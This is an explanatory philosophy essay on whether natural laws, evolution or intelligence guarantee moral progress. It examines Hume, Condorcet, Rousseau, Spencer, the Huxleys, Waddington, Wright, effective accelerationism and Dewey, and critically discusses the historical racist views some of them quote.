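# Do Natural Laws, Evolution or Intelligence Guarantee Moral Improvement?

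## The question and the terms it needs

Moral improvement is change for the better in the values or conduct of a person, society or other agent. Philosophers have disagreed since the eighteenth century about whether anything guarantees it. Some have looked for a guarantee in laws of history, some in evolution, as the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer did, and some in intelligence, reasoning that a mind that understands enough will see what is right and do it. Their opponents include the biologist T. H. Huxley, who denied that the products of evolution are good merely because evolution produced them, and the contemporary philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any goal.

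A society could master physics and biology, then use them to calculate the path of a shell, protect its soldiers from disease and conquer its neighbours. It would have learned a great deal. The question is whether that learning must eventually make it less willing to conquer.

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and Enlightenment theorist of progress, described a real counterpart to this case in *10th Epoch. Future Progress of Man*, the last chapter of his 1795 book. He wrote that Europeans in Africa and Asia first won respect and goodwill through their superior knowledge and the benefits of their trade, then destroyed that goodwill through monopoly, treachery and a bloody contempt for people of another colour or creed. Condorcet still expected more knowledge to end these abuses.

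### Intelligence, goals and power

Instrumental intelligence is skill at prediction, planning and finding means to whatever ends an agent has. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. A miser, for example, has money as a final goal, while most people want it for what it buys. Power is the ability to bring about what one wants, even when others resist. The conquering society has gained intelligence and power, but that doesn't tell us what its final goals are.

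The Scottish philosopher David Hume separated intelligence from goals in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740). He held that reason can influence conduct in only two ways. It can inform us that something exists which we then want or fear, or it can discover causes and effects and so show us how to get what we already want. Many philosophers think reason can also tell an agent what to want in the first place. The definition of instrumental intelligence therefore covers only the part of reason that both sides accept.

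Natural selection is the spread of heritable traits whose bearers leave more descendants or copies. Such a trait may be kind or cruel. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Progress* explains that, for realists, a society improves morally by discovering such truths. Pragmatists, the realists' main rivals in that entry, hold that a society improves by getting better at finding and solving the problems of living together.

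### What can improve

A person or a society can acquire better beliefs about right and wrong, better motives, better conduct or better institutions, and can improve in one of these without improving in the others. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, list nine types of moral progress, including better moral concepts, better moral reasoning and better compliance with valid norms. They do not claim that the list is complete.

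People can change their moral beliefs without changing their conduct. Many people in Western societies now think that the interests of animals count and find factory farming hard to justify, yet the majority still eat its products. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah found a similar lag in the history of the British slave trade and of foot-binding in China. People widely believed these practices were immoral long before they gave them up, and on his account it was collective shame and honour, not belief alone, that ended them. Conduct can also change while beliefs stay the same. A heavy fine may stop a factory owner from poisoning a river without changing his opinion of the people downstream.

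Anyone who claims that knowledge guarantees moral improvement has to specify what improves. Showing that knowledge leads to better beliefs does not show that a conquering society will treat its neighbours any better.

### What a guarantee would have to supply

A guarantee is a claim that improvement must follow from the laws and the stated conditions. To establish one, an argument has to supply:

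1. a law that predicts the change;
2. a standard by which the change is for the better, and which nobody has simply read off from the change itself;
3. a reason why the result holds for any agent that is intelligent or powerful, whatever else is true of that agent.

An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry began its analysis with two questions about any theory of progress: what conception of human well-being it uses, and what causes or laws it cites. Those questions cover the standard and the law. The requirement about every agent is needed because some thinkers make the claim about intelligence in general, with human history as only one instance.

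An argument can easily supply one of these and miss the others. Suppose a biologist shows that in some species, animals that feed their kin and drive off strangers leave more descendants than animals that treat all alike. If the trait is heritable and conditions stay the same, she can predict that it will spread. She has a law about conduct, but she has not shown that favouring kin is better than fairness, and her result covers only populations in that situation.

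The philosopher Dale Jamieson proposes that any plausible index of moral progress must count certain changes as progress, including the abolition of war and slavery, the reduction of poverty, the extension of liberty, and respect for animals. We can use his list as a standard for comparing two societies, but not to predict what either will do next or to show that every intelligent agent would move toward the items on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jamieson concedes that the list may reflect the liberal culture of his own time.

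Any agent with a plan does better, by its own standards, with accurate beliefs than with false ones. This claim applies about as widely as any claim can, to a burglar as much as a surgeon. But it doesn't predict any change in what either of them wants, and it gives no standard for judging the surgeon's aims to be better.

Hume stated the classic difficulty about the standard in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*. In every system of morality he had met, he wrote, the author begins by reasoning about God or human affairs in sentences joined by "is" and "is not", then switches without notice to sentences joined by "ought" and "ought not". Hume asked why this new relation should follow from premises that are entirely different from it. Philosophers now speak of the is-ought gap, meaning that premises about what is the case do not by themselves yield a conclusion about what ought to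 be. Facts can still be used in moral argument, but someone who predicts a less violent future and concludes that it will be better has relied on a further premise about violence and should state it. *Moral progress* (Sauer, Blunden and colleagues, 2021) names changes such as the end of chattel slavery and of foot-binding, then treats it as a separate question by what criteria they count as progress.

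Hume also saw how hard it is to extend such a claim to all minds. Some philosophers of his day held that right and wrong are eternal relations, visible to every rational being and binding on all of them. Hume answered, "'Tis one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it." He argued that these philosophers must also show that the relations necessarily influence the will in every well-disposed mind, however much those minds differ. He thought they could not, because we learn what causes what only from experience, and experience doesn't justify conclusions about minds we have never met. Even this demand concerns only *well-disposed* minds. A guarantee about intelligent agents in general would have to cover ill-disposed ones as well.

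Enlightenment believers in progress could close both gaps, but they needed a deist assumption to do it. In *Moral Progress*, Elżanowski (2013) traces their confidence to the belief that God had established the laws of the world and that its order was therefore good. On that premise, discovering the order and following it is already doing good, and Elżanowski allows that progress might then follow logically. Without the premise, the inference fails. He argues that people's actual values came from evolution and that simply following them does not guarantee progress. He still thinks that some moral progress occurred in Western civilisation and that science contributed to it, though far less than the growth of science would lead one to expect.

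### Guarantee, tendency and possibility

Elżanowski's position is coherent because a person can deny that moral improvement is guaranteed and still believe that it is likely under stated conditions, or merely that it is possible.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, G. W. F. Hegel and Karl Marx both thought progress was predetermined, worldwide and linear, with local setbacks as temporary aberrations. Immanuel Kant made a weaker claim, at least on the entry's preferred reading, which other scholars dispute. He argued that republics will not go to war with each other, because declaring war requires the consent of a public that would have to bear the burdens of war, and that peace in turn improves conditions at home. This is a conditional prediction, a forecast of what will follow if certain conditions hold, and it leaves open whether there will be any republics.

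Each claim requires different evidence. One learned society that keeps growing crueller while all the stated conditions hold is enough to refute a guarantee. It does not refute a tendency, just as one heavy smoker who lives to ninety-five does not refute the claim that smoking shortens lives. To refute a tendency, one has to show across many cases that improvement was no more common where the conditions held than where they did not. A long run of improvement does not establish a guarantee, since the conditions may lapse. One clear case of improvement is enough to show that improvement is possible, and for anyone who thinks slavery wrong, the abolition of chattel slavery is such a case.

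Most philosophers who now defend progress defend a modest version of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an emerging consensus on an idea of progress that is "merely possible, open-ended, local, and non-linear". That is enough for many everyday purposes, which don't require a belief that progress is guaranteed. *Knowledge Versus Understanding*, a paper on what drives moral progress, points out that parents teach their children values and legislators revise unjust laws on the assumption that people and societies can get better.

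Claims about tendencies also need evidence, however. A popular one is that moral progress often happens because many people reason their way to better moral beliefs. In *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, Rehren and Blunden (2024) examined the two main arguments for this claim, one based on general evidence that reasoning changes moral beliefs and the other on particular historical episodes. They concluded that the available evidence supports none of the empirical assumptions behind either argument. This lack of support does not show that reasoning has no effect.

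### Condorcet and Rousseau

Condorcet wrote his book while hiding from arrest, and it was published the year after he died in prison. In *Outlines of the Historical View of the Progress of the Human Mind*, the English version of 1802, he promises to show how nature has "indissolubly united" the advance of knowledge with liberty, virtue and respect for natural rights. The pace of progress might vary, but it could now "never be retrograde" unless an upheaval of the globe deprived human beings of their faculties and resources. He did not mean that people would become perfect. Keith Michael Baker, who translated the last chapter in 2004 for *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind*, generally prefers "betterment" to "perfectibility" because the English word now suggests absolute perfection more strongly than the French one did.

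Condorcet starts from the principle that general laws are regular and constant, on which the natural sciences rest. He asks why this should be less true of our intellectual and moral faculties. In his view, people most often harm the general welfare because they mistake their own interest, and they give in to their passions because they miscalculate or don't know how to resist. If they are taught the principles of morality and their true interests, he argues, their conduct will improve with their understanding. Better laws will complete the improvement by merging each person's interest with the interest of all, so that virtue becomes easier and temptation rarer.

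Condorcet's argument from the constancy of natural laws fails, because constant laws govern decay as well as growth. His mechanism, that people act better when they see their interests more accurately, is stronger, but it works only where wrongdoing comes from error. Where one group gains by robbing another, seeing its interests more accurately will make it rob more effectively, and Condorcet then has to rely on institutions to remove the conflict. His standard of improvement also needs scrutiny, since the advances he predicted included European settlers in the New World coming to "civilize or cause to disappear, even without conquest" the peoples he called savage.

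Condorcet's own history includes an awkward case, the end of domestic slavery in western Europe. Slavery had disgraced what he called the best days of "learned, free Greece", yet it ended under ignorant and ferocious conquerors. In *Sketch for an Historical Picture of the Advances of the Human Mind*, Jonathan Bennett's translation of the book, Condorcet gives three causes: the conquerors already had serfs and wanted land with people to work it, many of the slaves they found came from their own tribes, and Christian teaching on brotherhood condemned the practice. None of these is an advance in knowledge. He adds that the change did little at first for the people concerned, since a serf was almost as dependent as a slave and had less care from his master, so the institution changed well before lives improved.

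Jean-Jacques Rousseau had taken the opposite side forty-five years earlier. In 1750 the Academy of Dijon offered a prize for an essay on whether the restoration of the sciences and the arts had helped to purify morals. Rousseau won with *Discourse on the Sciences and the Arts*, which argued that it had corrupted them. He too claimed a law, writing that morals decline with the progress of the sciences and arts as regularly as the tides follow the moon. He cited Egypt, Greece, Rome, Constantinople and China as learned nations that sank into vice or servitude, and contrasted them with Sparta, the early Persians, the Scythians and the Germans. He argued that learning does this damage because it thrives on idleness, accompanies luxury, and teaches a politeness that gives people "the appearance of all the virtues without the possession of any". He added that societies come to reward talent instead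 of integrity, with a thousand prizes for fine discourses and none for fine actions.

Rousseau's cases are weak proof of a law. He chose them selectively, and much of what he reports about them is military defeat, which is poor evidence of vice. He even grants that human nature was no better before the arts refined manners; people could merely see through one another more easily, which spared them many vices. But one of his questions does not depend on the law. He asks who among us will know how to make good use of the truth if by luck we find it. Condorcet would have replied that people who understand their real interests will use it well, but this reply depends on the assumption that their real interests agree.

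## The view that evolution moves toward moral improvement

Condorcet thought better laws were needed to bring each person's interest into line with everyone else's. Herbert Spencer thought nature would do this by itself, by changing human character until people wanted only what they could have without harming anyone. In *Evolutionary Ethics*, Michael Ruse (1999) traces the idea that living nature improves back to Erasmus Darwin, Charles Darwin's grandfather, who believed that progress had increased happiness first among animals and then among people, and that people had a duty to continue it. Spencer turned this outlook into an argument that readers can check step by step.

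### Spencer's law of adaptation

Spencer published the argument in *Social Statics* (1851), eight years before Darwin's *Origin of Species*. He claimed that all evil comes from a mismatch between a creature's constitution and its conditions. A shrub sickens in poor soil, and a bachelor is unhappy because he can't afford to marry. Living things, he thought, continually reduce this mismatch. Greyhounds taken to the high Andes ran short of breath at first, but over generations they acquired better lungs. Spencer thought that character adapts in the same way. If it didn't, he argued, circumstances would either leave people unchanged or make them steadily less fit. In the first case education would be useless, and in the second the way to make a man virtuous would be to accustom him to vice.

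In his account, the growth of population forced human beings to live together while they still had the character that suited an earlier, predatory life. That life required them to sacrifice others to themselves. Society requires the opposite, that each person have only such desires as he can satisfy without reducing anyone else's ability to do the same. Crime, sharp trading and war all come from the old character surviving in the new conditions. Spencer then set out his proof and invited anyone who disagreed to find the error:

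1. All imperfection is unfitness to the conditions of existence.
2. Unfitness means having some faculty in excess, or some faculty too weak, or both.
3. Conditions give an excessive faculty too little exercise, and they demand more of a weak one than it can perform.
4. A faculty shrinks with disuse and grows with use.
5. This shrinking and growing must continue as long as any excess or weakness remains.
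6. In the end, therefore, all unfitness must disappear, and all imperfection with it.

He called progress a necessity because of step 4. He said that people who expected improvement merely because it had happened so far had only a "plausible speculation". He believed he had found the law that produced the improvement, and he thought his conclusion was as certain as the conclusion that all men will die. "Progress, therefore, is not an accident, but a necessity," he wrote, and he compared civilisation to the development of an embryo. His claim is a full guarantee of improvement, provided that the human race continues and the constitution of things stays the same.

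Spencer based his standard of good character on the greatest happiness, which he took to be God's purpose, rather than simply defining good character as adapted character. To achieve that purpose, he thought, each person would have to find complete happiness without shrinking anyone else's sphere of action, which he called justice. They would also have to avoid hurting others' feelings and take pleasure in their pleasure. He expected social life to produce exactly these traits. Like the deists whom Elżanowski described, he could connect the law to the moral standard because he attributed both to the Creator.

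The argument is weak because the law adapts people to whatever conditions last. If people in a society constantly practised cruelty, step 4 would imply that they would become more cruel. Spencer therefore needed a reason to think that social life rewards justice, and he looked for one in history. He said that slave countries were poorer than free ones and that free labour had turned out cheaper than slave labour. The East India Company conquered province after province and claimed nearly half the produce of the land as rent, yet it ended up some £50 million in debt. These examples are selective. They also show less than he wanted, because a policy can put a company in debt and still enrich the men who run it, who then have no reason to become more just.

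### From war to spontaneous altruism

In *The Data of Ethics* (1879), Spencer explained how conditions themselves would change. He defined conduct as acts adjusted to ends and traced its improvement up the animal kingdom. A cod must spawn a million eggs for two to reach breeding age, while an elephant finds food at a distance, defends itself and lives long. Spencer measured the advance by quantity of life, its length multiplied by its breadth. He included breadth because an oyster may outlive a cuttlefish even though the cuttlefish does far more in its lifetime.

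Animals that live at each other's expense can't complete this development. A hawk, for example, can feed its brood only by killing small birds. Spencer concluded that the highest conduct lets each creature achieve its ends without preventing others from achieving theirs, and also includes mutual help. He thought conduct could reach this stage only in permanently peaceful societies.

Spencer's account of how people become peaceful begins with war. A chief whose followers fight among themselves will lose, so he forbids quarrels and punishes those who start them. After his death his people fear his ghost, and his commands become sacred. Public opinion also restrains them. Under these controls, people learn to give up an immediate satisfaction for a distant benefit. Stable societies then form, in which people can see the effects of theft and violence and begin to avoid both for that reason. Spencer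 says a man with a truly moral motive refrains from murder because he pictures the victim's agony and lost happiness, not because he fears hanging. Trade contributes too, because people who exchange by agreement get used to claiming what they are due and respecting the claims of others.

*From Optimism to Pessimism*, an essay on Spencer's political thought, explains that he counted even slavery as an advance in this sequence, because conquerors had begun to enslave their victims instead of slaughtering them. He held that slavery was wrong under what he called absolute ethics but better than massacre under relative ethics, and he considered it a necessary stage on the way to free societies.

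A sympathetic person feels pleasure at others' pleasure and pain at their pain, and Spencer held that no faculty can grow once it brings its possessor more pain than pleasure. Where people suffer constantly, sympathy brings more pain than pleasure, so they become callous. As war, overwork and poverty decline, the balance reverses and sympathy grows. More sympathetic people then do more to relieve misery, which allows sympathy to grow further. Spencer thought this also depended on falling birth rates, because a population that kept pressing on its food supply would always produce misery.

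Spencer predicted that at the end of the process people would help one another as readily as good parents care for their children, without feeling it as a sacrifice. The sense of duty would fade too, since he thought its element of compulsion was left over from the fear of rulers, gods and neighbours. He gave the example of a man who first works because he ought to and later can't be persuaded to rest. There would be few calls for self-sacrifice, because few people would need rescuing. Children and ageing parents would still need care, public business would still take some effort, and there would always be fires, floods and shipwrecks. People would even restrain their generosity to give others a chance to be generous.

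By 1879 Spencer was claiming a little less. In 1851 he had claimed that all imperfection must disappear, but now he wrote that human nature might come close to complete adaptation to the world but "can never reach completeness". His 1851 chapter was titled "The Evanescence of Evil". In the 1892 abridgement, *Social Statics, abridged and revised*, he added the query "? Diminution" to that title in the list of contents.

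War matters more, because Spencer says that sympathy cannot develop far while people fight habitually, and that war trains them to hate and deceive foreigners while they love and tell the truth to fellow citizens. He saw some progress in international arbitration but admitted there was little in how "civilized" nations treated the peoples they dispossessed. If wars continue, his theory predicts a divided character, not a perfect one. His 1879 argument is therefore best read as a prediction of what will happen if peace lasts, although Spencer expected that it would. The argument also assumes that parents pass on the effects of their own experience to their children, a doctrine that Ruse reports was very heavily criticized at the end of the nineteenth century.

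### Huxley and Waddington: direction as a guide

T. H. Huxley had been a close friend of Spencer, but in his essay *Evolution and Ethics* (1893) he argued that morality often requires us to fight evolution. Fifty years later his grandson Julian Huxley, also a biologist, defended the opposite view in the Romanes Lecture at Oxford, published as *Evolutionary Ethics* (1943).

Julian Huxley had a stricter idea of progress than Spencer. A tapeworm is very well adapted to its conditions, so adaptation alone can't be the measure. In his biological writing, Huxley said that progress occurs when organisms gain control over their environment and independence from it. Warm-blooded animals, for example, can stay active in weather that stops a lizard. Most lineages do not progress in this sense, but specialise, stay much the same or die out. Only a few raise the upper limit of what living things can do.

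Human beings raised it again by passing on knowledge through speech and writing. Huxley thought they should aim to realise new possibilities, above all those that people value for their own sake, such as knowledge and beauty. From this he derived duties to respect each individual, to help individuals develop fully, and to build societies where this development can continue.

Huxley did not think any of this would happen automatically. In his essay "Transhumanism" (1957), he compared humanity to someone suddenly made "managing director of the biggest business of all", the business of evolution, without having asked for the job. The comparison allows for failure, since a managing director can ruin a company. He claimed that we can learn from evolution what progress is, but that further progress depends on us.

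The British biologist C. H. Waddington used the direction of evolution more directly as his standard. His essay "The Relations between Science and Ethics" appeared in Nature (1941) with comments by eight people, including Julian Huxley and the philosopher Susan Stebbing, and the discussion grew into the book *Science and Ethics* (1942). Waddington asked two separate questions: why anything feels good to us, and whether anything is good regardless of what we feel. According to the physicist J. D. Bernal's summary, quoted in a review of the book, Waddington answered the first by saying that things feel good when they satisfy the super-ego, Freud's name for the part of the mind that makes moral demands on us. He answered the second by saying that objective good is the direction in which evolution moves.

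He thus measures progress by the broad trend of evolution. In his view, moral beliefs serve to keep human society developing along that trend, and we can judge them by how well they do so. In his 1960 book *The Ethical Animal*, he argued that teaching gives human beings a second, non-biological way of evolving, which works only in creatures capable of ethical ideas.

Waddington offers a way to judge change but does not guarantee that change will be for the better. A society could go against the evolutionary trend, and he would then call it bad. But he takes his standard from the course of evolution itself, so if evolution had gone differently, it seems he would have had to call a different outcome good.

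### Cooperation on larger scales

More recent defenders of this view have started from cooperation. Natural selection seems to make cooperation difficult, because an organism that takes a share of the benefits of joint work without contributing will usually leave more descendants than its partners. Any theory that cooperation spreads must explain what stops such cheats.

In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry describe a series of events in which things that once reproduced independently came to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. Separate genes joined into chromosomes, simple cells combined into complex ones, single cells formed animals and plants, and solitary animals formed colonies such as those of ants. The last transition they describe is from primate groups to human societies with language.

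At each stage something ties the interests of the parts together:

- Genes on one chromosome are copied together, so none can easily multiply at the others' expense.
- The cells of an animal descend from a single fertilised egg and are close to genetically identical. A skin cell that never leaves descendants of its own still helps copies of its genes to survive.
- A sterile worker ant passes on its genes by helping relatives to breed.
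- Human beings use language to agree on rules, and they punish people who break them.

Maynard Smith and Szathmáry don't claim a guarantee, or even a general tendency. They see no theoretical reason to expect lineages to become more complex over time, and most bacteria have remained bacteria. Their work shows that selection can sometimes build cooperation out of competing parts, but not that the resulting wholes treat each other well. Ants of one colony will feed each other and tear apart the ants of another. Spencer's chief similarly kept the peace at home in order to win wars abroad.

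John Stewart, an Australian writer on evolution, made the stronger claim in *Evolution's Arrow* (2000) that evolution favours cooperation on ever larger scales. He argues that cooperation can produce benefits that no individual could produce alone, but that cheats usually prevent it by taking those benefits. His remedy is a manager, meaning anything with enough power over a group to reward contributors and restrain cheats. Genetic material does this for the molecules in a cell, and a government does it for citizens. A manager that takes a share of what the group produces gains when the group cooperates well, so selection favours managers that promote cooperation. Stewart adds that the controls can also be internal to the group's members, as inherited dispositions or moral codes.

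Stewart expects the trend to lead to a cooperative society that covers the planet. Until then, groups that cooperate better can outcompete others, but a global society would have no rival on Earth. He therefore holds that evolution will go further only if intelligent beings understand its direction and choose to advance it. On his view, evolution has tended strongly toward cooperation so far and may continue to do so.

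His manager can also be cruel. A ruler who takes a share of the harvest wants a large one, and he may get it by protecting the farmers or by enslaving them. Competition between states weeds out rulers who waste their people's work. Whether it also weeds out cruel rulers depends on whether cruelty is wasteful, a question Spencer tried to settle with the example of the East India Company.

### Wright on exchange and moral feeling

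The American journalist Robert Wright argues that people have a more direct reason to treat strangers well. His book *Nonzero* (2000) builds on the idea of a non-zero-sum game, an interaction in which both sides can gain, unlike poker, where one player wins only what others lose. New technology keeps making such gains possible across greater distances. People must communicate and trust each other to achieve them, and inventions such as writing, money and law help with both. Societies that organise mutually beneficial exchange become richer and stronger, and others copy them or fall behind. As people come to depend on distant strangers, they have more reason to care what happens to those strangers.

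Wright summarised the moral part of this argument in *Does evolution have a moral or spiritual dimension?*, a 2002 essay republished by Engelsberg Ideas. He writes that twelve thousand years ago people rarely extended compassion and decent treatment beyond their own village, whereas most citizens of economically modern nations now agree that people of every religion and ethnic group have certain basic rights. He attributes the change largely to economic and other interdependence. He describes a tendency, calling this outcome likely but granting that reasonable people can disagree about how likely. He also admits that the world still contains a tremendous amount of ethnic and religious strife.

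The mechanism protects people who have something to offer. Wright's trader has a reason to keep his customers alive and friendly, but much less reason to spare people whose land is worth more to him than their trade. Once the balance of power had shifted, trade did not protect the people who dealt with the Europeans Condorcet described.

Wright also defends the more modest claim that some species was very likely to evolve moral feelings eventually, whether or not it was ours. Natural selection favours caring for relatives, who share one's genes, and returning help among animals that meet repeatedly. In a species with rich feelings and a complex social life, he argues, these tendencies show up as love, compassion, guilt and a sense that good deeds deserve reward and bad ones punishment. His evidence is that the underlying traits evolved independently more than once, and that competition between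 species, such as predators and their prey, tends to increase complexity and intelligence. He concedes that nobody can rerun evolution, and that only one lineage has so far produced a species capable of extended moral reflection.

Wright distinguishes this from moral progress. He says human beings have become more moralistic than their ancestors, in that they pass judgement on one another, but they "may or may not have become in some sense 'more moral'". The same evolved feelings include hatred. Members of a lynch mob feel guilt, loyalty and a desire to see wrongdoers punished, and they may act on these feelings by murdering an innocent man. Even if moral feelings were certain to evolve, it would follow only that some creatures would care about right and wrong, not that they would judge or behave well.

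### Effective accelerationism

The newest version appeals to physics. Effective accelerationism is an online movement that wants technology, especially artificial intelligence, to advance as fast as possible. Two of its founders, the physicist Guillaume Verdon (writing as Beff Jezos) and the pseudonymous bayeslord, set out its theory in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022).

Jezos and bayeslord draw on the physicist Jeremy England, who proposed that matter driven by an outside source of energy tends under some conditions to settle into arrangements that are good at absorbing and dissipating that energy. They treat life as an arrangement of this kind and civilisation as its continuation. In their view, organisms, firms and cultures that capture more usable energy grow and spread, while the others shrink. They conclude that the universe has a bias toward larger and more intelligent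 civilisations, and that we should go along with it. They measure success by growth in a civilisation's energy use and intelligence, and have no special attachment to that intelligence being biological.

In this theory, decentralised competition, above all in markets, is supposed to select the forms of cooperation that produce growth. The theory's proponents distrust central control because it interferes with this selection. They sometimes claim a tendency and sometimes a guarantee. The thermodynamic bias they describe would only make an outcome probable, but they also tell readers that acceleration cannot be stopped, which the physics of probable arrangements does not support.

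A civilisation's energy use doesn't show how its people will treat each other. Two civilisations may use the same amount of energy even if one relies on free workers and the other on forced labour. Proponents of this view can count growth as moral improvement only because they already value growth.

### The two premises

All these arguments depend on the direction being real, meaning that something in the way evolution works produces the trend and will keep producing it. But the proposed directions differ. For Spencer the direction is toward peaceful character, for Julian Huxley toward control and new possibilities, for Stewart toward wider cooperation, and for Jezos and bayeslord toward energy use. Evidence for one trend is not evidence for the others, because one can increase while another declines, as when an empire extends cooperation over a continent by crushing the peoples who lived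 there. The philosopher Karl Popper doubted that any law of evolution could support such forecasts.

Defenders of this view also need the premise that evolution's direction is good. In 1851 Spencer based this premise on God's purpose. Waddington based it on a definition, and Julian Huxley based it partly on what people already value for its own sake. Wright speculates that the direction of evolution may itself be evidence of a divine purpose. The philosopher G. E. Moore criticized Spencer's inference from what evolves to what is good, and C. D. Broad (1942), in *The Relations Between Science and Ethics*, found serious difficulties in Waddington's account of how we know that something is good.

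People who accepted the first premise disagreed sharply over what the second required of them. Ruse describes how Spencer condemned militarism in the name of evolution, while German evolutionists used evolution to promote it. Andrew Carnegie thought evolution supported competition, while Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, thought it supported socialism. Two American palaeontologists argued that votes for women would violate evolutionary principles, and Wallace replied that progress would stall until women took control of evolution. Fossil evidence could not settle these disputes, because they were about which changes were desirable.

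## Whether what evolution produces is thereby good

Even if biologists knew which way evolution was going, anyone who called the result an improvement would still have to give a reason. In his lecture *Evolution and Ethics*, given at Oxford in May 1893, T. H. Huxley argued that this reason cannot come from evolution. He was the most famous defender of Darwin's theory in Britain, so some reviewers thought he was recanting.

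### T. H. Huxley's lecture

Huxley called the whole course of natural change the cosmic process. Among living things, it includes the struggle for existence, in which those better suited to their conditions survive and the others die out. He thought that moral feelings probably evolved. But immoral feelings evolved too, so "the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist". If an evolutionary origin counted in favour of a feeling, it would count in favour of cruelty as much as pity. Biology may explain how people came to have both, he said, but it gives us no better reason than we had before for preferring pity. He added that even a complete account of how our sense of beauty evolved would neither strengthen nor weaken our feeling that one thing is beautiful and another ugly.

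Huxley thought the phrase "survival of the fittest" had misled people, because "fittest" sounds like "best". In nature, conditions determine which organisms are fittest. If the northern hemisphere froze again, the fittest plants might be lichens, diatoms (single-celled algae) and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red. If it grew much hotter, perhaps only tropical jungle creatures could live in the Thames valley. These organisms would have survived natural selection, as human beings have, but nobody would call them morally better for it.

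Huxley also argued that goodness requires the opposite of what wins the struggle for existence. Human beings rose above other animals partly through cunning and ferocity, qualities that he said they share with the ape and the tiger. Once people lived in orderly societies, these qualities became faults, and people now punish many of the acts that helped their ancestors to survive. Virtue requires people to restrain themselves and to help their competitors instead of trampling them. Its aim is "the fitting of as many as possible to survive". Huxley concluded that a society improves morally by combating the cosmic process, not by imitating it. He was criticizing what he called the fanatical individualism of his time, whose supporters questioned whether a community may compel its members to contribute to its upkeep.

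Huxley thought people could make a good deal of progress in this fight. He argued that human intelligence had turned relatives of the wolf into sheepdogs, so it ought to be able to do something about people's savage instincts. But those instincts came from millions of years of severe training, and he did not expect people to subdue them in a few centuries. He also expected life on Earth to decline eventually, whatever people did. He believed that moral improvement is possible but that evolution does not guarantee it.

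Huxley's points about the murderer and the lichens are enough to defeat the inference from "evolved" to "good". His claim that goodness opposes the struggle for existence is stronger and harder to defend. Goslee (2004), in *Evolution, Ethics, and Equivocation*, describes an anonymous review in the London weekly the *Athenaeum*, whose writer noticed that Huxley treated nature as an evil while insisting that it had no relation to moral ends. If nature has no such relation, we should expect it to favour kindness in some conditions and cruelty in others. Huxley himself gives an example in his lecture of restraint that benefits animals, since wolves can hunt in packs only because they don't attack one another during the chase.

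The Spectator's *Professor Huxley on Ethics and Cosmic Forces*, published within days of the lecture, objected to Huxley's word "combating". Gravity pulls down a child who is learning to walk, but the child also needs gravity and friction to walk. The reviewer thought people modify and use natural forces in the same way, and that Huxley was wrong to call those forces an enemy. The correction is fair, but people can use natural forces for bad purposes as easily as for good ones. The reviewer's confidence that the purposes would be good came from a belief in divine providence, not from biology.

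### Spencer's reply

In a note to the lecture, Huxley admitted that social life and morality are, strictly speaking, part of evolution. He compared morality to the governor of a steam engine, which restrains the engine's speed but is also part of the engine. Spencer cited this note in a letter to the *Athenaeum* that August. He asked what had produced the ethical man if the cosmic process had not. He pointed out that he too had argued for restraints on individuals, and that he had described parental altruism as having been as essential as egoism since life began. He concluded that Huxley could not really have meant to oppose him.

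Spencer was right that morality has natural causes. The alternative was a source outside nature. The Catholic scientist St George Mivart believed that God gave human beings intellect and conscience, and he took Huxley's lecture as support for this view, but Huxley did not want the lecture used that way.

The philosopher Andrew Seth explained why Spencer's point doesn't settle the dispute. Seth, in *Man's Place in the Cosmos* (1893), distinguished a wide sense of "nature", which covers everything that happens, from a narrow sense, which leaves out the responsible acts of human beings. Morality is certainly part of nature in the wide sense, but so is murder, and being natural in that sense therefore recommends nothing. Seth thought that evolutionists won the argument with the wide sense and then slipped into the narrow one, explaining human conduct by the laws of animal life. He also insisted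 that where a belief or tendency came from is one question, and whether it is valid or good is another. (Some philosophers now argue that the evolutionary origin of moral beliefs gives us a reason to distrust them, which is a different use of the same facts.)

In a passage Goslee quotes, Seth imagined conditions under which people lost their ethical qualities one by one. Someone who judges goodness by survival could not call this a decline, because by that standard whatever survived would be best.

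Leslie Stephen, who reviewed the lecture from a position close to Spencer's, showed how easily survival can become the standard of what is good. He argued that morality extends the alliances that animals already form, and that it helps a people to hold its place in the world. He then asked whether a country should contain "a million red men or twenty millions of civilized whites". Stephen rejected the methods the Spanish and the English had used to exterminate peoples, but he believed that the fittest race would spread even without cruelty. Even if his forecast had been correct, it would not have shown that the replacement was good, least of all for the people who were replaced.

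Huxley replied to his critics in the *Prolegomena*, a long introduction he added to the lecture in 1894. He described a garden that a man has made on wild ground. The man is as much a part of nature as the weeds, yet he has to keep working against them, and if he stops they will overrun the garden. Huxley compared this conflict within nature to a person's two hands pulling against each other. If it was logically absurd to call the two sides antagonistic, he wrote, "I am sorry for logic", because they were antagonistic. He also qualified his praise of self-restraint. Outsiders would destroy a society whose members gave up all self-assertion, and a society in which self-assertion ruled would destroy itself, so people have to find a balance.

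The garden supports Huxley's main point, because the gardener decides which plants are weeds by his own standard of use or beauty, not one found in nature. The comparison becomes sinister when it is applied to people. Huxley imagined an administrator who runs a colony as a gardener runs a garden, and Goslee observes that overpopulation then forces this administrator to cull the colonists. Huxley considered that kind of selection both impracticable and undesirable. But the example shows that control over nature does not guarantee goodness either, since the result depends on the standard that the person in control applies.

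### Dewey on fitness

In *Evolution and Ethics* (1898), the American philosopher John Dewey agreed with Huxley that moral life is a constant struggle but denied that it is a struggle against nature. He pointed out that a gardener uses one part of nature to control another. The vegetables may be foreign to the plot, but the sunlight and moisture they need are ordinary parts of nature.

Dewey then used the lichen example against Huxley. If fitness depends on conditions, human fitness depends on the conditions humans now live in, which include social institutions, habits, demands and ideals. Under these conditions, the kind of ferocity that helps a tiger eat will put a man in prison. Dewey concluded that the people fittest for the whole of the existing conditions are also the best, and that "the unfit is practically the anti-social".

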